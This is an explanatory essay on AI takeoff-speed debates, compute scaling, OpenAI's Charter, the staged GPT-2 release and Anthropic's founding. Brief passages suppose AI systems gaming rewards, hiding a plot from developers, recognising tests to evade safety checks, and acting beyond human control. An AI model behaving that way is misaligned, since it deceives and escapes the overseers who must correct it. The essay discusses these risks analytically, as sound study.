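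If progress depends on computing power rather than algorithms, a surprise jump is less likely. A small team could find an algorithm without anyone noticing and run it the same day, but a giant computer is expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. The expense also makes it less likely that anyone outside the few richest companies would reach AGI first.

On April 23, 2018, after a conversation with Altman, Zilis reported to Musk that OpenAI's program for playing the full five-on-five version of the video game Dota 2 was improving faster than expected. Its "sharp rise" in performance was apparently making people at OpenAI worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. This evidence is third-hand, because Zilis was passing on what Altman had told her about his staff, and it concerns the date of AGI, not the takeoff.

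A sharp rise in wins can also come from steady improvement. In the Elo system, which rates chess players' skill, a player 400 points below an opponent wins about 9 percent of the time, and a player 400 points above wins about 91 percent. A program that gains 100 points a week would go from 9 to 91 percent against the same opponent in eight weeks. In the eight weeks before that, the same weekly gain would have raised its chance of winning only from 0.1 to 9 percent. Staff who watched the program beat stronger and stronger teams could easily have mistaken steady improvement for acceleration.

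On May 16, 2018, Dario Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez published the data behind the new view. OpenAI's *AI and compute* reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and grown more than 300,000-fold. If it had doubled every two years, like the number of transistors on a chip, it would have grown only sevenfold. The longer analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, covers systems from a 2012 image-recognition network, trained on two graphics cards in less than a week, to the DeepMind program that taught itself Go in 2017. Most of the growth came because researchers found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

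Compute can't keep growing through higher spending indefinitely. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost several million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, and concluded that the absolute limits were "far away". If compute kept growing tenfold a year, though, spending would rise from $5 million to $1 trillion, a factor of 200,000, in a little over five years, or about six if chips doubled in value for money every two years. The post predicted several more years of growth only if there was enough economic incentive, and the trend did slow down.

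The post doesn't mention a takeoff, and a steady trend in computing power doesn't imply one. If each tenfold increase makes AI better by about the same amount, exponential growth in spending produces steady progress. But according to the post, companies used most of their AI hardware to run finished models and could switch much of it to training, which is a reason to expect jumps. Karpathy put Google's yearly profit at about $20 billion. A tenth of that could have bought about 400 times as much hardware as a $5 million training run, an increase that would take nearly two and a half years at the trend's rate of doubling every 3.4 months. Engineers would still have had to make that many chips work together.

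The computing explanation also understates the importance of ideas. In an appendix, OpenAI lists important results that needed little computing power. One is the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published on the same day as Sutskever's June 2017 update. It used about 20,000 times less computing power than the Go program, and it became the basis of OpenAI's GPT language models and most of their rivals. The transformer still fits Karpathy's description, because it became powerful only as labs spent far more on training it.

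### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

OpenAI also employed one of the leading critics of the hard-takeoff argument, the computer scientist Paul Christiano. In July 2017 he and Dario Amodei were the only members of its safety team, according to *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. On February 24, 2018, Christiano published an essay called *Takeoff speeds* on his blog.

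Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed based on economic growth, so people can use it without agreeing on what intelligence is. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output currently grows by about 3 percent a year and takes over 20 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year. In a fast takeoff, growth would jump from ordinary rates to several thousand percent a year, with no period of intermediate growth.

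Christiano mainly argued that someone would build a slightly weaker AI before anyone built a very powerful one, because a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one. The weaker AI would have almost as large an effect on the world, so whoever built the stronger one would be competing in an economy that weaker AI had already transformed. He thought most technologies had developed this way and that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception.

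He applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, and expected an AI that improves itself slowly to come before one that can do so quickly. In Bostrom's terms, the machine's share of the effort to improve it would grow over years instead of going from nothing to nearly everything at once.

Yudkowsky and Altman had both pointed to the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or engineering, so changes that would have made them slightly good at both didn't spread. AI companies want useful machines, so they would pay for one that was slightly good at science. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a later critique of this answer, moved its author only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

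Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats Christiano as the successor to Hanson's side of the 2008 debate. Yudkowsky replied at length to Christiano's essay in 2021. He accepted that a slightly weaker AI would come first but denied that it must have nearly as much effect. For example, DeepMind's first AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, had much of the technology of the second, but only the second was good enough to start replacing laboratory methods. Similarly, an AI that could hide only 95 percent of a plot from its developers would do nothing, because they would catch it, while one that could hide the whole plot might act.

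Yudkowsky also rejected economic growth as a test of takeoff. He expected regulation and slow adoption to hold growth near normal rates until an AI killed everyone, so a takeoff might never appear in economic data. The same objection applies to the fear that an AI's owner would seize power, because a company could gain enough power to take over a government before its AI had much effect on world output.

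These replies show that gradual progress in technology can have sudden effects, but not that it usually does. Christiano's argument is stronger for abilities that people would pay for in a weaker form, such as programming or research, than for hiding a plot, since nobody would sell an AI that can almost do that. In a later discussion, he put the chance of a slow takeoff at about 70 percent, so he didn't consider a fast one a remote possibility.

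"Slow" is also a misleading name. In one example from *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, AI can do anything people can, and its output triples every year. If human output stays constant at 1, the economy develops like this:

| Year | Output of AI | Total output | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
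| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Output grows by 98 percent in the first four years, just short of the doubling required by Christiano's definition of slow. It would meet the definition if human output also grew by 1 percent a year. In both cases, AI goes from about 1 percent of the economy to half of it in four years, which would feel fast to people living through it. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, in Tom Davidson's later model AI goes from 20 percent of human jobs to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

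A gradual takeoff makes it harder for one lab to take over the world. If every lab's AI output triples each year, a lab six months ahead produces only 1.7 times as much as its rival. To take over, the leading lab would need a growing lead or help from a government.

### What Amodei said about speed

Amodei was more careful about speed than Sutskever or Musk. In June 2016, shortly before he left Google for OpenAI, he and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper described five ways AI could cause accidents, such as finding an unintended way to score points or behaving badly in situations unlike its training. Amodei told Wiblin that he had deliberately focused on what could go wrong rather than how powerful the system was. A cleaning robot or an AGI could make the same mistake, so the argument didn't depend on any particular takeoff speed.

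Wiblin's interview with Amodei came out on July 21, 2017, nine days after Sutskever's forecast. Amodei was sure that AGI would come eventually but gave no date. He preferred the term AGI to superintelligence because "no one knows whether a machine will rocket past human level". When Wiblin asked how much a superhuman AI could achieve, Amodei imagined that someone built an AGI tomorrow and made 100,000 copies of it. He said the copies might work out within days how to scan human brains into software and extend life indefinitely, or they might just be "more humans to talk to".

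As a former biophysicist, he saw reasons for the slower outcome. Scientists had already made many of the easy discoveries, and experiments on living things take time however clever the experimenter is. He still guessed that machines "could probably make things happen pretty fast", but he didn't think anyone knew. The question was partly how fast AI would change the world, which could happen slowly even if AI itself improved quickly.

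Dario Amodei thought AGI would be more dangerous if it came soon. Kaufman (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, summarizes a talk in which Amodei worried that researchers were making more progress on building AI that predicts and acts than on giving it complex goals. Work on goals could catch up if AGI took a long time, but the risk was much higher if AGI needed only extensions of existing methods and "a lot of scaling". By this argument, a short wait for AGI would be dangerous even if the takeoff were gradual.

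But he told Wiblin that delay might not help with the hardest safety problems, since researchers might be able to solve them only in the last couple of years before AGI. He also suggested that the builders of an AGI could ask it for advice on humanity's situation before using it for anything else. This would work only if the AGI was honest and its builders could wait, which would be hard if a rival was a few weeks behind.

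Amodei was also making the case for scaling inside OpenAI. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Patel interviewed him about an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it, Amodei argued that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and range, the length of training, a goal that still works at large scale, and two technical conditions that keep training stable. He dates the document to 2017 but also recalls that GPT-1, released in June 2018, had just come out when he wrote it. He may have written it after Sutskever's forecast and Karpathy's email, so it isn't clear who influenced whom.

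Dario Amodei says in The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that he and a group who later co-founded Anthropic were among the first to recognize the trend, in 2019 and 2020, when models cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train. Sutskever and Karpathy had already written that computing power was decisive, so the group contributed more by measuring the effect than by suspecting it. Their measurements for language models, published in January 2020, showed that ten times as much computing power, used efficiently, reduced a model's prediction error by about 11 percent, with no sudden jumps. But a model's abilities can improve abruptly even while its error falls smoothly. Amodei told Patel that GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, could continue a list of house sizes and prices by working out the pattern, though nobody had trained it to do so.

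The hypothesis explains what makes AI better, but not what happens when AI begins to design its own successors, so someone could accept all seven factors and still expect a takeoff to last weeks or decades. Amodei recalls giving scaling about a 50 percent chance of working when he first saw the results in 2019. By 2026 he had a view on speed, and told Patel he expected AI's effects to be "extremely fast, but not instant", because companies need time to adopt it.

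## How the fears entered OpenAI's rules and Anthropic's founding, 2018 to 2021

In April 2018, less than two months after Musk left its board, OpenAI published a Charter of about a page that turned several of the founders' private arguments into public promises. The mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and OpenAI would consider it fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve this. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to the usual meaning, except that the system must work independently and abilities nobody pays for don't count.

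### What each clause guards against

| Promise in the Charter | The fear behind it |
|---|---|
| Avoid uses of AGI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power" | An owner who rules through AGI |
| Put the duty to humanity first and minimize conflicts of interest | An owner who puts profit first |
| Stop competing with a careful project that gets close to AGI first, and help it | Losing control of AI in a rushed race |
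| Stay "on the cutting edge" of AI | Having no influence because others build AGI |
| Publish less over time, but share more research on safety, policy and standards | Careless or malicious people copying dangerous work |

The Charter's first promise came seven months after Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that nobody should be able to become a dictator through AGI. They had wanted a structure that made this impossible, but the Charter only commits OpenAI to behave well with whatever influence it gets. It doesn't specify who decides when power is "unduly" concentrated. Musk had given a similar assurance in 2017, saying he didn't want to control the final AGI, but his co-founders were unwilling to rely on it.

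The promise to stop and assist is the most unusual. Brockman had told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI wasn't willing to destroy the world in a close race, and this clause turned that position into a procedure. In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, one fewer team usually lowers the risk of disaster. But OpenAI's staff would also widen the leader's advantage by joining it. The clause addresses the fear of an accident by making one project more dominant, much as Hassabis had imagined.

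OpenAI limited the promise to a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". In 2018 DeepMind was the lab most likely to get close to AGI first, and Sutskever and Brockman had written months earlier that they shared Musk's worry about a dictatorship under Hassabis. It is unclear whether they would have accepted DeepMind as value-aligned.

### Could the two-year trigger work?

OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested a typical trigger of "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Those two years come before AGI, whereas a hard takeoff starts once AI is roughly at human level. A hard takeoff therefore doesn't by itself prevent the trigger from working. If everyone can tell that AGI is near, OpenAI can join the leading project before the rapid progress begins.

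The trigger fails if AGI is a surprise. Suppose a rival is one algorithm away, as Altman thought possible in 2015, and has a chance h of finding it in any given year. The chance that it succeeds within two years is

1 − (1 − h)²

which is above one half only if h is above about 29 percent. If h is 10 percent, the two-year chance is 19 percent, and it is still 19 percent the day before the discovery.

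Legg's forecast from the end of 2011 has the same problem, although its median was 2027. If someone adopts his log-normal curve and updates it only on the fact that AGI hasn't arrived yet, the chance of AGI in the next two years never rises above about one in three. To reach the trigger, OpenAI would need new evidence that the rival was close, and much of that evidence would be inside the rival's lab. If the rival followed the Charter's advice to publish less, OpenAI would find it harder to judge how close the rival was.

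Takeoff speed still affects how much harm a mistake does. OpenAI could recognize the leader a year late in a soft takeoff and still be useful, but in a hard takeoff a delay of a few weeks might be too long. The clause also applies only if the other project gets close "before we do", so two labs that each believe they are ahead would both keep competing.

The promise could still do some good long before anyone acted on it. In the simplest version of the racing model, halving the enmity between teams doubles the level of safety they choose, unless they were already close to complete safety. An offer to help a rival might reduce enmity if the rival believed it.

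### GPT-2, the first test of withholding

OpenAI first acted on the publishing clause in February 2019, with a language model called GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a neural network adjusts during training, and was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. OpenAI announced the results in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but withheld the full model, the training code and the data. The announcement's seven authors included Sutskever and three future founders of Anthropic: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and Jack Clark.

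At first OpenAI released only a small version. In May it adopted a staged release, with time between steps to look for harm.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million |
| May | 355 million | 345 million |
| August | 774 million | 762 million |
| November | 1,558 million | 1.5 billion |

The reasons OpenAI gave were all about misuse. People might use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse, or produce spam and phishing messages. None of this requires a takeoff, and GPT-2 was too weak to start one. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and OpenAI usually needed a few tries to get a good sample.

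Fear of a fast takeoff may have played an indirect part in the decision to withhold GPT-2. In the announcement, OpenAI quoted the Charter's sentence about publishing less because of safety and security concerns, and said GPT-2 might represent "the early beginnings" of such concerns. Clark told MIT Technology Review that if the field succeeded in building AGI, it would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating its own. So the immediate reason for withholding GPT-2 was the risk of misuse, and a second was to practice for AGI. The announcement doesn't mention Sutskever's 2016 reason for secrecy, that someone might use open research to set off a hard takeoff.

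Many researchers objected to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reports that academics who worked on language reacted mostly negatively, and that some thought OpenAI only wanted publicity. The Next Web quotes one researcher complaining that journalists had seen the large model in advance but no researcher he knew of had. In Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, Sam Bowman of New York University said the decision felt like a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed research without improving long-term safety. Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and Nvidia said in the same article that it was too early to withhold any research. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to release the model, accepts that misuse was a fair concern but argues that suppressing access is appropriate only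 for certain kinds of dangerous technology.

The critics were right that others could copy GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, and Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times as many. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, an independent researcher named Connor Leahy announced that he would publish his own copy in defiance of OpenAI. Leahy changed his mind after talking with OpenAI and others. But within days of the August release, two students at Brown University published a model of the full size, so OpenAI had delayed the public release of such a model by only about six months.

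OpenAI had promised only to delay the release. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington followed its example and held back their largest models. The Allen Institute's chief executive, Oren Etzioni, praised OpenAI's intent in MIT Technology Review but asked "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

### What the monitoring found

OpenAI watched for misuse and shared the larger models with outside partners. In a Cornell study, 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, and 83 percent found real *New York Times* articles credible. A person had picked the best of GPT-2's articles, as a propagandist would. A center on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that someone could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists or jihadists.

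By November OpenAI had built a detector that recognized about 95 percent of the full model's text. On a website with few machine-written posts, most of the detector's alarms could still be false. If GPT-2 wrote 1 percent of a website's million daily posts, a detector that classified 95 percent of both human and machine-written posts correctly would catch 9,500 of GPT-2's posts but wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so 84 percent of its alarms would be false. With 99.9 percent accuracy, the low end of what OpenAI thought a working system would need, 9 percent of the alarms would be false.

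OpenAI found "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the episode, covers the monitoring and the research with partners. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI couldn't be aware of every threat, as it acknowledged. If ten groups had been misusing GPT-2 and OpenAI had a 10 percent chance of noticing each, it would have had a 35 percent chance of missing all ten. But no major harm became known after the full release, so the critics were probably right that this model wasn't very dangerous.

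OpenAI justified releasing the full GPT-2 model partly on the grounds that its text was only slightly more credible than the August version's. Readers in a Cornell study gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. The full model's lead over the May version was more than four times its lead over the August version. OpenAI's reasoning could justify almost any release, because a lab that compares each model only with the previous one can reach any level of danger in small steps.

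Staged release also works only if the withheld model stays secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose makers began with hosted access in 2022. Someone leaked the model 12 days later.

OpenAI dropped staged release for GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. From 2020 it sold access through an online service, which let it monitor how customers used the model and cut off their access. This was both safer and more profitable than publishing the model, so it is hard to tell from the choice which motive mattered more.

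### A company with a limit on profit

On March 11, 2019, a month after it withheld GPT-2, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a new "capped-profit" company. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in the announcement that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that OpenAI would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years.

In the announcement's safety section, OpenAI warned that AGI could "cause rapid change" in three ways. Machines might pursue goals their operators had specified badly, malicious people might subvert AI systems, or the economy might grow out of control without improving human lives. OpenAI didn't say how rapid the change might be. It also left out the main danger discussed in the 2017 emails, that the company which built AGI, or its owner, would hold too much power.

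OpenAI's structure addressed that danger. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only a minority of directors could own a stake in it. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had three of the eight seats, and no single person had the majority Musk had asked for in 2017.

The limit on profit affected how the wealth from AGI would be shared, but not who would control AGI. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. If they invested $100 million, for example, they could receive at most $10 billion. They would get all of a $5 billion payout, but only 1 percent of a $1 trillion payout. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable investments in history, so it makes sense mainly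 for people who thought AGI might produce enormous wealth.

In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, the machine learning researcher Irpan (2020) asked how anyone could know that the 100-fold cap wouldn't become 1,000-fold, and what would stop OpenAI from moving further towards an ordinary company. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and in 2021 Altman said they were down to single-digit multiples. OpenAI also reportedly agreed to raise the cap by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate a cap doubles about every four years, so it does little to limit the returns of patient investors.

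### Fear or the need for money?

OpenAI took investors because it needed computing power, a need that had already led to the 2017 talks about a company. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI would license some of its technology "to fund our efforts to build AGI", but did not have to license any of it.

OpenAI's need for money doesn't explain the restrictions, though. An ordinary start-up that needed billions would not have capped its investors' returns or told them in writing that the Charter came first. OpenAI might have added the restrictions partly to keep its idealistic staff and protect its reputation. But the restrictions, especially the terms of the Microsoft deal, also fit the founders' earlier worries well.

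OpenAI took Microsoft's money but excluded AGI from its commercial rights, to try to keep the most powerful product out of Microsoft's control. DeepMind's founders had reportedly tried to do the same with Google in 2014.

The fears were also connected to money. In its Charter, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because advocacy alone would not be enough. If that costs billions, anyone who accepts the argument also has to accept investors.

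### Which promises survive

In October 2025, after 18 months of negotiation, OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, the kind of company Brockman had wanted in 2017. Investors' returns are no longer capped. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, got 26 percent of the company and Microsoft got about 27 percent.

| Promise | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Stop and assist a careful rival | Still in the Charter |
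| Avoid unduly concentrating power | Still in the Charter |
| Publish less, except on safety | Still in the Charter, though OpenAI has released some open models |
| Nonprofit control | The foundation chooses and can remove the company's directors |
| Capped returns | Gone |
| No commercial rights to AGI for Microsoft | Apparently gone |

The stop-and-assist promise survived the restructuring, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned to keep the nonprofit in control. The interview's summary also says the foundation's safety committee has "real teeth" but may lack the will to use its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics, explains that the company must consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, and that the committee can require it to reduce risks. These powers are stronger than anything in the 2016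 bylaws.

OpenAI's mission has become vaguer. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to help build "safe AI technology" and was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Neither the foundation's mission nor the company's now mentions safety explicitly. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts professor who studies nonprofits, told Fortune that this would make it hard to hold their boards accountable for safety. OpenAI says that the mission must always guide its safety decisions, but a mission of benefiting humanity gives directors wide discretion.

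The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft weakened in stages. The October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any built after AGI. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracked the clause through OpenAI's web pages, concluded that the clause appeared to end on April 27, 2026.

OpenAI's reasons for releasing models have also changed. In 2015 the founders presented openness as a way to spread power. On October 1, 2022, Altman emailed the board that he wanted to publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before the start-up Stability or someone else did. In the email, which Willison quotes and which became an exhibit at the 2026 trial, Altman wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

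In August 2025 OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. Testing this beforehand was better than watching for misuse afterward, because nobody can take back a model that others have downloaded.

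OpenAI also returned to the subject of takeoff in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which argued that the safest course was to reach AGI soon, while there was less spare computing power, and have a slow takeoff. This turned the fear of a hard takeoff into a reason to hurry. The argument works only if hurrying doesn't also lead companies to build more computers, and OpenAI was building more. More recently, OpenAI has said it expects AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress "within the next few years". This is recursive self-improvement, though the statement doesn't specify how fast it would be.

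### Why Anthropic's founders left

Dario Amodei led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and left OpenAI at the end of 2020. Seven people, including his sister Daniela, started Anthropic early in 2021. Their explanations for starting it have become sharper over time.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela said they wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group that agreed about AI and safety. Dario described the bet as scaling plus safety. Neither criticized OpenAI, but they had been making this bet inside a larger organization and wanted one devoted entirely to it.

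Dario was blunter by 2025, when he said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that OpenAI's leaders had accepted the case for scaling but hadn't seemed to take the consequences seriously. According to The Decoder, he said that he left because he had lost trust in the leaders' sincerity, and that people at the top made the key decisions about governance, safety and releases even while he was leading GPT-3. Business Today (2026) reports that he told Bloomberg in June 2026 that there was no point in arguing with people he didn't trust and whose vision he didn't share. Fortune adds that Anthropic's founders thought OpenAI emphasized commercial products too much.

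The later statements come from the head of a competitor, who gains if customers and recruits distrust OpenAI. But the early ones may have been too polite, since a new company has little to gain from a public quarrel. The two accounts are also compatible, because people who trusted OpenAI's leaders could have pursued the same research there. In 2017, long before Anthropic existed, Sutskever and Brockman had also told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgment.

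### Compared with the arguments of 2015

| | OpenAI's founders in 2015 | Anthropic's founders, 2021 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they distrusted | Google and DeepMind | OpenAI's leaders |
| Place in the race | First | Near the front |
| Main purpose | Spread the power of AI | Learn to make large models safe |
| Research | Open for now | Share safety work, keep most work on capabilities private |
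| Legal form | Nonprofit | Public benefit corporation |

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded that people they didn't trust were likely to build powerful AI, so they should build it too. But in 2015 Altman and Musk mainly feared what a powerful owner would do with AI. In 2022, Dario Amodei described existential risk as an AI acting on its own and doing "something really scary that we can't stop". He called this argument "at least potentially legitimate", which is much more cautious than Altman's claim that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

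Anthropic also had a new reason to build large models itself. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company argues that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so a lab that studied small ones would learn the wrong lessons. It admits that safety research on large models could speed up the race.

In the same document, the company says that AI systems that help with AI research could make the transition "especially swift", and that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries. Dario Amodei argued more concretely in 2022 that some abilities appear suddenly even though a model's prediction error falls smoothly. In his example, a model with 5 billion parameters always failed at adding three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion was right 70 or 80 percent of the time. He thought this might be a small-scale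 version of what people feared would happen near human level, though he wasn't sure it was the right comparison.

A smooth trend can produce such a jump if a task needs many correct steps in a row. With 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time finishes the whole task 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it finishes 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent per step it finishes 82 percent of the time.

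This jump in ability between two sizes of model is a warning about staged release, since people who tested the smaller model would have seen no sign of what the larger one could do. It is weaker evidence for a hard takeoff, because engineers may need a year or more to build a model twenty times larger. The change would also be sudden in time only if AI itself shortened that work.

The founders didn't know which dangers would appear, so they planned to use several safety methods at once. If two methods each catch 90 percent of a model's bad behavior, and they fail independently, only 1 percent gets past both. But a model that suddenly became able to recognize when people were testing it might get past every method.

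Dario Amodei also said in 2022 that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build models "way bigger" than those of other labs. The company trained its first Claude model that spring and held it back for about six months, partly to avoid starting a race. The race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. Anthropic gave up a chance to be first, which is good evidence that the founders meant what they said. The delay is also an example of how little one careful lab can do to prevent a race when another is ready to go ahead.

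In the racing model, a third team that is always careful barely changes the risk unless it wins much more often or changes how the others behave. Amodei claims that Anthropic has changed how the others behave. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic was the first to publish a policy tying stricter safeguards to more capable models, and that the other companies followed within months. This supports his claim only partly, because publishing a similar policy is easier than exercising the same restraint. By then he also counted Anthropic among the few companies that could build frontier models, so its own effect on the race had grown.

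Anthropic is also the kind of rival that the stop-and-assist clause in OpenAI's Charter describes, a lab that puts safety first and might reach AGI before OpenAI does. To use the clause, OpenAI would have to judge Anthropic careful enough to deserve help. Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI because they didn't trust its leaders, would have to let OpenAI's staff into its most sensitive work.
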